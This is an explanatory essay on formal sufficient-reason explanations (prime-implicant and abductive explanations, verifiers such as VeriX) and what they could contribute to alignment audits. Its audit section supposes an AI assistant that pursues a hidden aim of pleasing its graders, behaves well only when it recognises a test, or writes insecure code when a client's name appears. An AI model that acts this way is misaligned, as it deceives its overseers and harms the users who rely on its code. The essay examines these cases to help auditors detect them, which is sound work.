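# What exact sufficient-reason explanations can contribute to safety audits of large AI models

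## What is a sufficient reason, and what does a safety audit need to know?

In machine learning, a sufficient reason for a decision is a set of input features whose values guarantee that the model makes the same decision, however the rest of the input varies. This guarantee requires a proof. The best-known explanation methods instead run the model on a sample of altered inputs and estimate which features mattered, and these estimates can be wrong without anyone noticing. Research on provable explanations is called formal explainability or logic-based explainability. It took shape around 2018, with classifiers far smaller than today's large AI models.

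An alignment audit is a systematic search for hidden goals or unsafe behaviour in a model that appears well behaved. The model is usually a large language model, the kind behind chat assistants and coding agents. Auditors want reliable results, and a proof is about as reliable as a statement about a model can be. Whether sufficient-reason proofs would help auditors depends on what the proofs establish and what the auditors want to know.

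### Sufficient reasons

A classifier takes an input and returns one decision from a fixed list. The input consists of features, such as an applicant's income, the brightness of a pixel, or the result of a blood test, and each feature has its own range of possible values. *Delivering Trustworthy AI through Formal XAI* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2022; "XAI" means explainable AI) treats the classifier as a function from combinations of feature values to decisions. Let f be that function, x the input under discussion, and f(x) the decision on it.

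None of this depends on how the classifier computes f(x). The running example in the same paper is a tiny neural network with two inputs, each 0 or 1. The network adds them, subtracts 0.5, replaces a negative result with 0, and outputs 1 if the result is above 0. It computes "the first or the second", and so does a table with four rows. Anything defined in terms of f alone is the same for both. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) starts from this observation. Its classifiers compute a probability and compare it with a threshold, but its explanations concern only the resulting function from features to yes or no.

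Now let S be a set of features. S is sufficient for the decision f(x) if

> for all allowed x′: if x′ agrees with x on S, then f(x′) = f(x).

An input agrees with x on S if it has the same value as x for every feature in S. The allowed inputs can be the whole input space or only inputs near x, and this choice matters a good deal.

The condition alone is too weak, because the set of all features always satisfies it: the only input that agrees with x on every feature is x itself. A sufficient reason must therefore also be subset-minimal, meaning that removing any feature from S breaks the guarantee. This is a weaker requirement than having the fewest features possible, since a different, smaller set may also satisfy the condition.

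To find out whether a sufficient set S contains removable features, it is enough to try dropping its features one at a time. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) points out that adding features to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient, because fixing more features leaves fewer possible inputs. So if some much smaller part of S were sufficient, every set between that part and S would be too, including one that lacks a single feature of S.

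An alarm with four sensors, a, b, c and d, is an example small enough to check by hand. Each sensor reads 0 or 1, and all sixteen combinations are allowed. The alarm sounds if (a and b) or c. Sensor d has no effect. One night the alarm sounds with readings a = b = c = 1 and d = 0. The table lists the sets that can be built from a, b and c.

| Sensors held at 1 | Inputs that agree | Does the alarm always sound? | Can a sensor go? |
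|---|---|---|---|
| none | 16 | no, it is silent at a = b = c = 0 | |
| a | 8 | no, it is silent at b = c = 0 | |
| b | 8 | no, it is silent at a = c = 0 | |
| c | 8 | yes | no |
| a, b | 4 | yes | no |
| a, c | 4 | yes | yes, a |
| b, c | 4 | yes | yes, b |
| a, b, c | 2 | yes | yes, any one of them |

Adding d to any of these sets doesn't change the answer in the third column, so d can always be removed. The alarm's decision therefore has exactly two sufficient reasons, {a, b} and {c}. Both are subset-minimal, and {c} is the smaller of the two.

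The explanation {a, b} is correct, and neither element can be removed from it. But there can be more than one sufficient reason, and someone who receives only this one does not know that c alone would also have set off the alarm. They might well disconnect a, expecting the alarm to stop, and it would keep sounding.

Sufficient reasons are also specific to particular inputs. Suppose that on the following night a = b = 1 and c = d = 0. The alarm sounds again, but this time its only sufficient reason is {a, b}. Although c = 1 would also trigger the alarm, c was 0 that night, so this doesn't explain why the alarm sounded.

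### Contrastive explanations and the link between the two

The person who wanted silence was asking another question: what would have to change for the decision to be different? A set Y of features can alter the decision if

> there is an allowed x′ such that x′ agrees with x on every feature outside Y, and f(x′) ≠ f(x).

A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of this kind. On the first night, silencing the alarm requires switching off c and at least one of a and b, so the contrastive explanations are {a, c} and {b, c}. The definition requires only that some change to Y alters the decision. An on-off sensor's reading can change in only one way, but an income or a word can change in many, and a contrastive explanation does not imply that all or even most of those changes would alter the decision.

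The definition also doesn't specify what the decision changes to. When a classifier can return more than two decisions, one may want to know why it returned P rather than a particular Q. *Why this and not that?* (Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2025) defines several problems of this form and answers them by computing causes for both P and Q and comparing them. It also shows that the framework covers existing contrastive explanations, in a version that asks for the smallest set.

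Sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations determine each other, because each family consists of the minimal hitting sets of the other. A hitting set for a family of sets shares at least one member with each of them, and it is minimal if removing any member would stop it from being a hitting set. The alarm's sufficient reasons are {a, b} and {c}. A set that hits both must contain c and either a or b, so the minimal hitting sets are {a, c} and {b, c}, which are the contrastive explanations. The same method recovers the sufficient reasons from the contrastive explanations. Sensor c alone hits both {a, c} and {b, c}, and a hitting set without c needs both a and b, so the minimal hitting sets are {c} and {a, b}.

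Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* that every sufficient set shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation, for every classifier they consider and every input. They derived this from results that Raymond Reiter published in the 1980s on diagnosing faulty systems, but there is also a direct argument. If a sufficient set S had no feature in common with a set Y that can alter the decision, changing only Y would leave all of S in place, so the decision could not change. This contradicts the assumption that changing Y can alter the decision.

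For the other direction, suppose S hits every contrastive explanation but is not sufficient. Then some allowed x′ agrees with x on S but gets a different decision. The features on which x′ and x differ form a set that can change the decision, so that set contains a contrastive explanation. None of its features are in S, which contradicts the assumption that S hits every contrastive explanation. The sufficient sets are therefore exactly the sets that hit every contrastive explanation, and the minimal sufficient sets are the minimal sets that do so. The same argument with the roles exchanged shows that the contrastive explanations are the minimal sets that hit every minimal sufficient set.

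It follows that a feature appears in some sufficient reason if and only if it appears in some contrastive explanation. A feature that appears in neither, like d, has no bearing on the decision. It also follows that a feature that appears in every sufficient reason is a contrastive explanation by itself. The alarm has no such feature, so changing a single sensor's reading could not have silenced it.

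*On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) describes an imaginary college that admits applicants who passed the entrance exam and have at least one of the following: an earlier application, good grades, or work experience. Greg passed the exam, has applied before and has worked, but his grades are poor. There are two sufficient reasons for admitting him: the exam with the earlier application, and the exam with the work experience. The exam is in both, so failing it would have been enough to keep him out, which makes the exam a contrastive explanation. By the hitting-set rule, the only other contrastive explanation is the earlier application together with the work experience. Had he lacked both, Greg would not have met the second requirement, because his grades are poor.

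But the rule requires knowing every sufficient reason for the decision. Someone who knew only one of Greg's two sufficient reasons would wrongly conclude that taking away his earlier application gets him rejected. Darwiche and Hirth warn that a decision can have a very large number of sufficient reasons, so the list for a sizable model will normally be incomplete.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea is much older than machine learning. In logic, an implicant of a formula is a combination of conditions that makes the formula true whatever else is true. A prime implicant is one that stops being an implicant if any condition is removed. This definition comes from the philosopher W. V. Quine. The formula for the alarm has two prime implicants, "a and b" and "c".

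A sufficient reason is a prime implicant that the input being explained satisfies. *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) therefore classes prime implicants as a global property of the classifier and the explanations built from them as local. On the alarm's second night, "c" was still a prime implicant, but it was no longer a sufficient reason because the input didn't satisfy it.

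Shih and colleagues introduced the notion to machine learning under the name of prime-implicant explanations, or PI-explanations. At about the same time, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) reached it through abduction, which is reasoning from an observation back to hypotheses that would account for it. In *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, they treated the classifier's decision as the observation and the feature values as the hypotheses, and called the results abductive explanations. Their method applies to any model that can be written as a set of constraints for an automated solver, and they tried it on neural networks.

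The same paper gives the main reason people usually settle for a subset-minimal explanation. The number of solver calls needed to find one grows linearly with the number of features, while finding a smallest explanation can take exponentially many calls.

The term "sufficient reason" comes from Darwiche and Hirth, who credit the idea to Shih and colleagues. The terms "prime-implicant explanation" and "abductive explanation" are also still in use. In *Logic-Based Explainability*, Marques-Silva (2024) describes the prime-implicant and abductive approaches as equivalent, but prefers the abductive one because it extends more easily to models whose output is not a plain yes or no.

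Darwiche and Hirth also proved that every decision has at least one sufficient reason, which is the empty set if nothing in the input can change the decision. They proved, too, that two decisions sharing a sufficient reason must be the same decision. Without this second property, the same explanation could be given for opposite decisions. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev describe two friends who apply to the same bank for a loan. The bank's software rejects one and approves the other, but gives the same age range and income range as the reason for both decisions.

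The story is invented, but this kind of failure does occur. The same authors report that tests of sampling-based explanation methods found such conflicts up to 99.7% of the time for some datasets and models. That figure is the top of the range, and it comes from advocates of the rival approach. Still, sufficient reasons exclude the failure by definition, provided that both applicants are among the allowed inputs.

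### What an alignment audit tries to establish

A language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a given text continues. Its input and output are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An activation is a number that a unit inside the network produces for a particular input. Auditors can read the tokens directly, but need further work to interpret the activations.

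Developers turn such a network into an assistant by training it further to follow instructions and decline harmful requests. This training can correct only behaviour that appears during it. The resulting model could behave well wherever its developers looked but badly elsewhere, or behave well for reasons that will not last. Alignment audits are searches for such cases. The developer's own safety researchers carry out many of them, often before a release, and government institutes, independent evaluation organisations and academics carry out others. What auditors can do depends heavily on their access. Outsiders who can only send messages to a model must work with prompts and replies, while someone who has the network's weights (the numbers fixed in training) can record its activations, change them, and observe the effects.

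The definitions above apply to a language model only once someone has specified the features and the decision. The tokens of the prompt are the obvious features. The decision is less obvious because the network returns a probability for every possible next token at each step. The decision could be the most probable token, or it could be a label of "safe" or "unsafe" that a second program gives the whole reply, in which case f covers both the model and the labelling program. For models that return a number, Marques-Silva offers another option, which is to count two outputs as the same if they differ by no more than a chosen amount. An auditor could then ask which parts of a prompt guarantee that the probability of a refusal stays within five percentage points of its current value.

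Suppose a coding assistant writes a program with a security hole, and an auditor wants to prove what in the prompt caused it. The cause might be the difficulty of the task or the name of the client. The difference matters because a hole that depends on the client's name is evidence of something much worse than clumsiness. A claim about a trigger may apply only to this reply, or it may be the general claim that the assistant writes insecure code whenever that name appears. The general claim is much stronger, but the two are easy to confuse.

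An auditor with no suspicious reply to start from may also want to know whether any prompt the assistant might receive would make it write insecure code. Formally, the question is whether there is an allowed x for which f(x) is the unsafe decision. A single transcript can show that there is, but no feasible number of harmless transcripts can show that there isn't, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ different prompts of a hundred tokens, and testers will see almost none of them. Before a release, a developer would most like to claim that the unsafe behavior is absent, which is the kind of claim that testing is least able to support.

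Auditors also need to know what inside the model produces the behaviour, and the alarm shows how this differs from the questions about prompts. One engineer could build the alarm from two logic gates and another from a stored table with sixteen entries, and nobody who only pressed sensors could tell the two devices apart. But if one wire were cut in each, they might fail in different ways. Mechanism matters to auditors for a similar reason, because developers keep modifying their models after testing them. A model that has learned not to write insecure code may respond to further training differently from one that has only learned to recognise a test. Claims about mechanism refer to units, layers and activations, none of which appear in the definition of a sufficient reason.

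Alignment audits take their name from the claim that a model has a hidden aim, meaning one that it pursues without disclosing it and that its developers did not intend. For example, training might leave an assistant seeking high marks from whoever grades its replies, whether or not the replies are right. No single reply would reveal this, because a flattering answer could also come from an honest mistake or from imitating flattering text. The evidence has to come from many decisions taken together, above all from situations where pursuing the aim and appearing well behaved require different actions. This is also the least precise of the claims, because an unsafe decision can be defined in terms of f and x, but there is no agreed way to define what it is for a model to have an aim.

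A sufficient reason is a theorem about one decision. It concerns the features of one input and holds over a stated range of alternatives to that input. Which of these claims can such a theorem support: those about triggers, about whether a behavior occurs anywhere, about inner mechanism, or about hidden aims?

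## What does the guarantee promise, and over which inputs?

The claims a sufficient reason can support depend on how strong its guarantee is and how many inputs it covers. A counterexample is an allowed input that agrees with x on S but gets a different decision, and a single counterexample shows that S is not sufficient. An explanation method is sound if none of the explanations it returns has a counterexample. For the alarm, a small table was enough to rule out counterexamples. For a neural network, this is done with a verifier, a program that takes a network and a range of inputs and either proves that a property holds throughout the range, returns a counterexample, or stops without an answer.

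### Proofs and samples

Anchors, a popular sampling-based method that Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2018, has a similar aim. It returns a set of features that is supposed to settle the decision, but it judges candidate sets by their precision:

The precision of S is the probability that f(x′) = f(x), where x′ is a randomly altered input that agrees with x on S.

This probability depends on how the method alters inputs. For text, Anchors uses a language model to suggest replacement words that fit the context. It then runs the classifier on a sample of the altered texts and looks for a set of words with high estimated precision.

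*On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues, 2021) proves that every sufficient set has precision 1. This follows directly from the definition, as long as the method generates only allowed inputs.

An estimated precision of 1 doesn't prove that a set is sufficient, because a sample can miss rare counterexamples. Suppose a set leaves twenty on-off features free, and one of the 1,048,576 possible combinations changes the decision. A random sample of a thousand combinations has about one chance in a thousand of including it, so the estimated precision will almost certainly be 1 even though the set isn't sufficient.

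Exact checks show that such failures can be common. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (Marques-Silva, 2023) reports checks of Anchors' explanations for boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. Only 3.0% of the explanations were insufficient on a lending dataset, but the figure was between 80.5% and 99.7% on the other four datasets. Marques-Silva concedes that these checks treated every combination of feature values as possible, including combinations that no real person has. Later tests that accounted for background knowledge about the features gave less negative results on average.

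A failed check doesn't show how many counterexamples there are. Narodytska and colleagues (2019) therefore estimated how common counterexamples were for a simplified kind of neural network. According to Marques-Silva, the chance of a different decision was significant.

La Malfa and colleagues ran their own comparison on small networks that classify film reviews and tweets as positive or negative. They allowed each word outside the explanation to vary within a region around its 15 or 25 nearest neighbours in meaning. Anchors' explanations had an average precision of 0.971 to 0.996, depending on the network and the dataset, but at most 12.5% of them were sufficient, and for one network none were. They had expected Anchors to do well because its own replacements range more widely than this region. However, the region also contains points that correspond to no word, so some of the counterexamples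 may be inputs that nobody could type. La Malfa and colleagues note that Anchors was never designed to give this guarantee, and they show how to repair its explanations by adding the fewest words that make them sufficient.

### Importance scores

Other popular methods give every feature a score instead of selecting a set. SHAP, the best known of these, approximates Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in the 1950s to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. Here the features are the players. Fixing the features one by one at their actual values can change the model's average output over all inputs that are still possible. A feature's Shapley value is the change that occurs when that feature is fixed, averaged over all orders in which the features can be fixed.

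Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, argue that even exact Shapley values can mislead. They call a feature relevant if it appears in at least one sufficient reason, and irrelevant otherwise. Marques-Silva gives an example in which the irrelevant feature has the largest Shapley value. The classifier has four on-off features and outputs 1 if feature 4 is on and exactly two of the other three are on. The input to be explained has all four features on, so the output is 0.

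The only sufficient reason is {1, 2, 3}. With these three features on, the output is 0 whatever feature 4 does, and switching off any one of them changes the output to 1. Feature 4 is therefore irrelevant. Its Shapley value depends on how many of the other features come before it in the order:

| Fixed before feature 4 | Average output before | Average output after | Change | Share of orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
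| none of 1, 2, 3 | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 | 1/4 |
| one of them | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| two of them | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| all three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

The average change is 11/64, or about 0.17. Each of the three relevant features scores about −0.12, so ranking features by the size of their scores would put the irrelevant one first.

Defenders of Shapley values can reply that 0.17 correctly measures how feature 4's value affects the output in general, which need not match a list of what settles one particular decision. The classifier never outputs 1 unless feature 4 is on, so fixing it on does raise the average output. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, consider a similar objection. They answer that an irrelevant feature, which appears in no contrastive explanation either, should have no importance for the decision. They also point out, in the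 earlier paper, that early proponents of these scores promised that any feature with no influence on the prediction would score zero.

That promise doesn't resolve the disagreement, because the two sides mean different things by "influence". Feature 4 has a lot of influence on the classifier overall, but none on this decision once the other three features are fixed. The example still shows that a ranking of Shapley values isn't enough to identify what determined a particular decision.

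The critics have proposed their own fix. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) traces the problem to dividing up the average output, and sets conditions for a replacement quantity. One simple replacement equals 1 if the fixed features are sufficient and 0 otherwise. In the example, features 1, 2 and 3 would then score 1/3 each and feature 4 would score 0. But these scores are at least as hard to compute as the old ones, according to the same paper, and the old ones already require too much computation for most models.

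SHAP approximates Shapley values because computing them exactly takes so much computation, and the approximation adds errors of its own. Huang and Marques-Silva compared SHAP's ranking of features with the exact ranking for 3,200 inputs from six small datasets. The rankings agreed completely for only 3.5% of the inputs. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) still presents the use of Shapley values as a prime example of provable lack of rigour.

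### Which inputs are allowed?

The choice of allowed inputs determines how useful a sound explanation is. The guarantee is strongest when it covers the whole input space, because a sufficient reason is then a general rule. If a client's name were a sufficient reason for insecure code over the whole space, the assistant would write insecure code in response to every prompt with that name in that position.

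Guarantees over the whole space are hard to obtain for networks that read text. Such a network represents each word by a vector, called its embedding, which has five numbers in the networks of La Malfa and colleagues. If the words outside S could take any vectors, almost any decision would change, and the only sufficient set would usually be the entire text. La Malfa and colleagues therefore allow only limited changes, which they define in two ways.

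The first is the epsilon-ball, which contains every vector within a distance ε of the word's own vector. This works well for images, where a small change in the numbers is a small change in brightness. The ball is harder to interpret for words. If ε is small, it may contain no other word's vector, and then the guarantee covers only the original text.

The second uses actual words. It encloses the word's k nearest neighbours among the embeddings in the smallest box with sides parallel to the axes. If, in two dimensions, "good" is at (0, 0), "fine" at (1, 2) and "great" at (2, 1), the box runs from 0 to 2 in both directions. It covers all three words, but also the corner (2, 2), where there may be no word. La Malfa and colleagues accept this because a verifier handles boxes more efficiently than tighter shapes. The extra space makes the guarantee stronger than necessary, so an explanation can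 include words it would not need if it only had to hold for actual replacements.

The box is also limited because the embeddings were trained on sentiment classification, which tends to place words with similar sentiment close together. The neighbours of "good" are therefore likely to be other words of praise. A guarantee over this box covers replacing "good" with "great" but perhaps not with "bad", though someone checking a sentiment classifier might be more interested in the second replacement.

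Much depends on the size of the region, as one of their examples shows. For the review "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings", the smallest explanation with ε = 0.1 is already the whole text. Since no smaller set is sufficient, freeing any single word, even "of" or "the", can change the decision. The explanation is correct, but the reader learns from it only that the network is fragile around this review.

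At the other extreme, if the decision stays the same however all the words vary within their balls, nothing has to stay fixed and the smallest sufficient set is empty. The same happens with the alarm if the allowed inputs differ from the first night's readings in at most one sensor. No single change turns it off, so its only sufficient reason is empty. If two sensors may change, the reasons {a, b} and {c} return. An empty explanation therefore means only that no allowed change was large enough to alter the decision, which may still have a basis in the input.

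Between these extremes, the smallest explanation stays the same size or grows as the region grows, because a set sufficient for a larger region is also sufficient for any smaller region inside it. The definition doesn't specify how large the region should be. An auditor who receives a three-word explanation without the value of ε or k can't tell how strong its guarantee is, and whoever chooses that value can often make the explanation longer or shorter without changing the model.

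Marques-Silva's 2024 survey calls explanations over a limited region "distance-restricted". It presents them as a trade-off, since they give up global validity but can be computed with existing tools for testing a network's resistance to small input changes. The loss of global validity matters for claims about triggers, because a distance-restricted reason built on the client's name would apply to prompts close to the one the auditor tested but would guarantee nothing about a different request from the same client.

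### Leaving out implausible inputs

The whole input space includes many nonsensical inputs. A bank's software could in principle receive an application from a twenty-year-old with thirty years of work experience, and most strings of tokens are gibberish. Even if a short explanation fails only on inputs like these, it must include extra features to rule them out. Marques-Silva describes a solution, which is to infer from data which combinations of values can occur and require the guarantee to hold only for those.

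This can shorten explanations considerably. Suppose that sensors a and b of the alarm sit side by side and always give the same reading. Over the inputs that remain possible, {a} is sufficient on the first night, because b must be on whenever a is. {b} is sufficient for the same reason, and {c} is still sufficient. The old reason {a, b} is no longer minimal. But the new explanation {a} omits b, even though the alarm's formula uses both. When two features always vary together, either can replace the other in an explanation, so the explanation doesn't show which of them the model uses.

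A more serious problem for safety work is that constraints inferred from ordinary data rule out whatever that data lacks, and attackers deliberately write prompts that ordinary users don't. A guarantee restricted to plausible prompts might therefore exclude the ones the auditor is worried about. The inferred constraints can also be wrong, and a proof that relies on a false constraint may not hold for inputs that do occur.

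Computing the explanations can also become harder, because the proof has to cover both the plausibility test and the model. This can be difficult even if the model is trivial. Suppose a classifier returns its first feature, and that feature is 1 for an input x. Let the plausible inputs be x itself and all inputs whose first feature is 0 and whose other features satisfy some logical formula. The empty set of features is sufficient exactly when the formula can't be satisfied, and no one knows an efficient general method for deciding that. For text, the most natural plausibility test would be another language model, and the proof would then have to cover two large networks.

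### What has to be trusted

Even with the right set of allowed inputs, the proof applies to a mathematical description of the model, which somebody has to produce in a form the verifier can use. La Malfa and colleagues used two verifiers, and one of them, Neurify, accepts only square two-dimensional grids as input, which doesn't suit text. Any change made to fit a verifier could make the verified network differ from the one in use.

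Rounding is a subtler source of differences. Computers store the numbers in a network with limited precision, and the same network can give slightly different results on different hardware. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic applies to the running program only if the rounding errors are too small to change the decision. The verifier may also round numbers, which can make its proof wrong unless it accounts for the rounding errors.

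The verifier is a program and can contain bugs. In other areas of automated reasoning, solvers normally produce a certificate that a much simpler program can check. Marques-Silva reported in 2024 that researchers had done this for explanations only when the classifier is monotonic, meaning that raising a feature's value never lowers the predicted class. Neural networks are not in general monotonic, so an auditor who receives a sufficient reason for one has to trust the software that produced it.

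Verifiers can also run out of time. La Malfa and colleagues set a two-hour limit in some of their tests, and for certain values of ε they obtained no explanation. If a method removes a feature only after the verifier has proved that removing it cannot change the decision, the feature stays when the verifier times out. The resulting set is still sufficient, but it may not be minimal. An auditor should therefore ask how many of the reported features were kept because removing them can change the decision, and how many because the verifier timed out.

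### Choosing which reason to report

One difficulty would remain even if the software were flawless, because someone chooses which reason to report when a decision has several sufficient ones, as on the alarm's first night.

Huang and Marques-Silva use a classifier with three on-off features that outputs 1 if features 1 and 2 are on, or if feature 1 is off and feature 3 is on. It can be read as a lending rule in which members of a favoured group (feature 1) get a loan if they have a steady job (feature 2), and everyone else gets one if they have a guarantor (feature 3). For an applicant with all three features, there are two sufficient reasons for approval. One is group membership and the job, and the other is the job and the guarantor.

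A bank that would rather not discuss the group can report the second reason. That report is true, because this applicant has a guarantor and would have got the loan without belonging to the group. But for an applicant with a steady job and no guarantor, group membership decides the outcome, and a reader couldn't tell this from the report.

A user can easily get a convenient explanation. The method of La Malfa and colleagues lets the user assign a penalty to each word and returns the explanation with the lowest total penalty. If the user sets the penalties on certain words high enough, the method will avoid those words whenever an explanation without them exists.

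They built this option for the opposite purpose, to detect bias. They call a decision biased if changing only the protected words, such as the names in a film review, can alter it. They prove that this is the case exactly when every sufficient set includes at least one of those words. In a review of *Frida* that names its star and its director, they found no explanation that left the names out. But the bank passes this test, because changing the group alone would not have altered this applicant's loan. The result also depends on the allowed inputs, which for *Frida* covered a box around each word's 375 nearest neighbours.

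One remedy is to demand every sufficient reason. Algorithms for listing them exist, but Huang and Marques-Silva point out that the number of reasons can grow exponentially with the number of features. A method from La Malfa and colleagues can list all the smallest explanations, but for the alarm's first night it would produce {c} and leave out {a, b}.

A remedy that takes less computation is to report the features that appear in every sufficient reason, which Marques-Silva calls necessary. An auditor can find these features without listing the reasons. Each necessary feature is a contrastive explanation by itself, so the auditor only has to free each feature in turn, hold the others fixed, and use the verifier to check whether the decision can change. Nobody can hide a necessary feature by choosing a different reason. But in the lending example, only the steady job is necessary, so this report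 would also omit the group, and on the alarm's first night the report would be empty.

To be sure of seeing the group, an auditor has to ask for every relevant feature, meaning every feature that appears in at least one sufficient reason. Whether a feature is relevant doesn't depend on which explanation anyone chooses, but it is harder to check than whether a given set is sufficient. Checking sufficiency means searching for one counterexample. To show relevance, the auditor has to search exponentially many sets for one that is sufficient with the feature and insufficient without it. Huang and Marques-Silva note that an efficient method exists for decision trees, but that the general problem belongs to a class that computer scientists believe is harder than searching for a single counterexample.

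## How are these explanations computed, and on which networks has it been done?

The standard way to find a sufficient reason is the deletion algorithm, which frees features one after another and searches for a counterexample each time. Most methods for neural networks refine this algorithm.

### One feature at a time

The algorithm begins with every feature fixed at its actual value, which always guarantees the decision. It then goes through the features in some order and does the following for each one:

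1. Free the feature, leave free whatever is free already, and keep the rest fixed.
2. Use the verifier to find out whether the decision can now change.
3. If it can't, leave the feature free. If it can, fix the feature again for good.

The features that are still fixed at the end form a sufficient reason.

On the alarm's first night, sensors a, b and c read 1 and d reads 0. If the algorithm tries to free the sensors in alphabetical order, it can free a and then b, because c keeps the alarm sounding. It must keep c fixed, because freeing c as well would allow a = b = c = 0, which would not sound the alarm. It then frees d, and the result is {c}. If the algorithm starts with c instead, it can free c, because a and b together keep the alarm sounding, but it must then keep a and b fixed. The result is {a, b}. The order alone therefore determines which of the alarm's two sufficient reasons the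 algorithm finds, and how many sensors it contains.

A single pass through the features produces a subset-minimal set. The algorithm keeps a feature fixed only when it has a counterexample that changes only that feature and those already freed. Freeing more features later doesn't rule out the counterexample, so the feature can't become removable.

*VERIX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) applied this algorithm to image classifiers. The system also returns the counterexamples, so every pixel in an explanation comes with an altered image that the network classifies differently.

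Each explanation takes one query per feature. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 pixels and so takes 784 queries. In each query, the verifier may have to rule out the other nine digits, so one explanation can require up to 7,056 separate proofs.

Testing all the features in parallel would be quicker, but freeing every one that passes can give a wrong answer. Changing one sensor alone cannot silence the alarm on the first night, so all four would pass. The algorithm would then return the empty set, even though switching off a and c together silences the alarm.

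Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, point out that the opposite step, identifying features that must stay fixed, can safely be done for many features at once. If some features are already free and freeing one more would allow the decision to change, that feature must stay fixed whichever others are freed later. A program can show this without a verifier if an adversarial attack, which is a quick search for a small change that fools the network, succeeds.

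### How hard the problem is in theory

The networks in this research mostly consist of ReLU units, which compute a weighted sum and replace a negative result with 0. For these networks, finding a counterexample is NP-complete. One can easily check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly for every network, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

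A subset-minimal explanation takes one such search per feature, but a smallest one is harder to find. The question is then:

> Is there a set S of at most k features such that f(x′) = f(x) for every allowed x′ that agrees with x on S?

This requires one search inside another, because there are exponentially many candidate sets and proving that any one of them is sufficient is already hard. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) prove that for ReLU networks the problem is complete for Σ₂ᴾ, a complexity class that most experts believe is strictly harder than NP. Earlier proofs covered only networks with binary inputs and outputs, and theirs extends to continuous ones.

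They also prove that, with n features, guaranteeing a set whose size is within a factor of slightly less than √n of the smallest is just as hard as finding the smallest set. For 784 pixels, √n is 28, which allows a very large error, though this number is only indicative because the theorem concerns growing n.

Bassan and colleagues note that these worst-case results don't determine how long a heuristic method takes in practice. The methods described below produce explanations that are only subset-minimal, or weaker, and use a well-chosen feature order to keep them short.

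### Exact verifiers and bound propagation

How long a query takes depends on the verifier. VeriX uses one called Marabou, which can be exact. Each ReLU unit either passes its sum on or returns 0, and once this is fixed for every unit, the whole network is a linear function that is easy to analyse. A network with n ReLU units has up to 2ⁿ combinations of these states, and an exact verifier searches them, ruling out many at a time.

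Bound propagation avoids this search by computing a range for each unit, layer by layer. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher et al., 2025) illustrates it with a toy network that has three inputs and two classes. The network assigns the input (0, 1, 1) to class 2. Suppose features 2 and 3 stay at 1 while feature 1 varies between 0 and 1. A hidden unit with weights 2, 2 and 1 then has a value between 3 and 5. Propagating the ranges to the output gives a score between 15 and 22 for class 1 and between 46 and 55 for class 2. Class 2 always scores higher, so features 2 and 3 are sufficient.

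These ranges ignore how units vary together. If two units both equal x, which lies between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but subtracting the ranges gives anything from −1 to 1. This extra width builds up from layer to layer. Better versions of the method, such as CROWN and DeepPoly, bound each unit by linear functions of the input instead of plain numbers, which reduces the extra width but doesn't eliminate it. When the final ranges overlap, the verifier can't determine whether a counterexample exists. The deletion algorithm then keeps the feature, as it does after a timeout, even if the feature could have been removed.

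Wu and colleagues measured this effect. They let each free pixel change by up to ε, a fraction of the full brightness range. On MNIST, with ε at 5%, explanations from the exact verifier had 181 pixels on average and took 175 seconds. Bound propagation took 106 seconds but produced explanations of 331 pixels. On GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs, with ε at 0.5%, bound propagation increased the explanation size only from 357 to 385 pixels, but it saved no time. They attribute the difference to the bounds usually being tight enough when ε is this small.

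Bound propagation's main advantage is scaling to larger networks. The first neural networks that Ignatiev and colleagues explained in 2018 had a single hidden layer of 15 or 20 units. With bound propagation, VeriX produced explanations for a traffic-sign network with 106,416 ReLU units, at an ε of 3%. Each check took about 8.5 seconds, and a full explanation took almost two and a half hours.

VeriX has also explained a network for a practical task, estimating from wing-camera images how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centreline. The output is a distance, so the explanation guarantees that the estimate stays within a chosen tolerance. The images have only 27 × 54 pixels. An explanation took about two minutes at an ε of 3% with a small, fully connected network (one in which every unit receives input from the whole previous layer). With a convolutional network, whose units each receive input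 from a small patch of the image, it took almost two and a half hours.

### Better orders and fewer queries

The order in which the algorithm frees features affects the length of the explanation, so it should free unimportant features first. Since the user doesn't know in advance which features matter, VeriX estimates their importance by replacing each pixel in turn, either with black or with its inverse, and recording the change in the network's confidence. It then frees the pixels with the least effect first. On MNIST this gave explanations of 181 pixels, compared with 294 for random orders. On the traffic signs the difference was smaller, 357 compared with 384. Wu and colleagues also tried a hundred random orders on each of the first ten MNIST test images, and almost all of them gave longer explanations than VeriX's order.

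Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) improve on this order in their next system, VeriX+, described in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Blacking out a pixel can be a much larger change than the explanation has to cover, so they vary each pixel only within ε. They then use bound propagation to compute the lowest score the predicted class could receive. Pixels for which this score stays high come first in the order.

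VeriX+ also saves queries by freeing pixels in groups. It tests half of the pixels in a single query and frees them all if the decision can't change. Otherwise it splits the group and tries again. This avoids the mistake of parallel testing because each query lets the whole group vary at once. VeriX+ finds the same explanation that the deletion algorithm would find if it tested the pixels in the same order. If no pixel matters, two queries are enough, but if every pixel has to stay, the splitting brings the total to more than one query per pixel.

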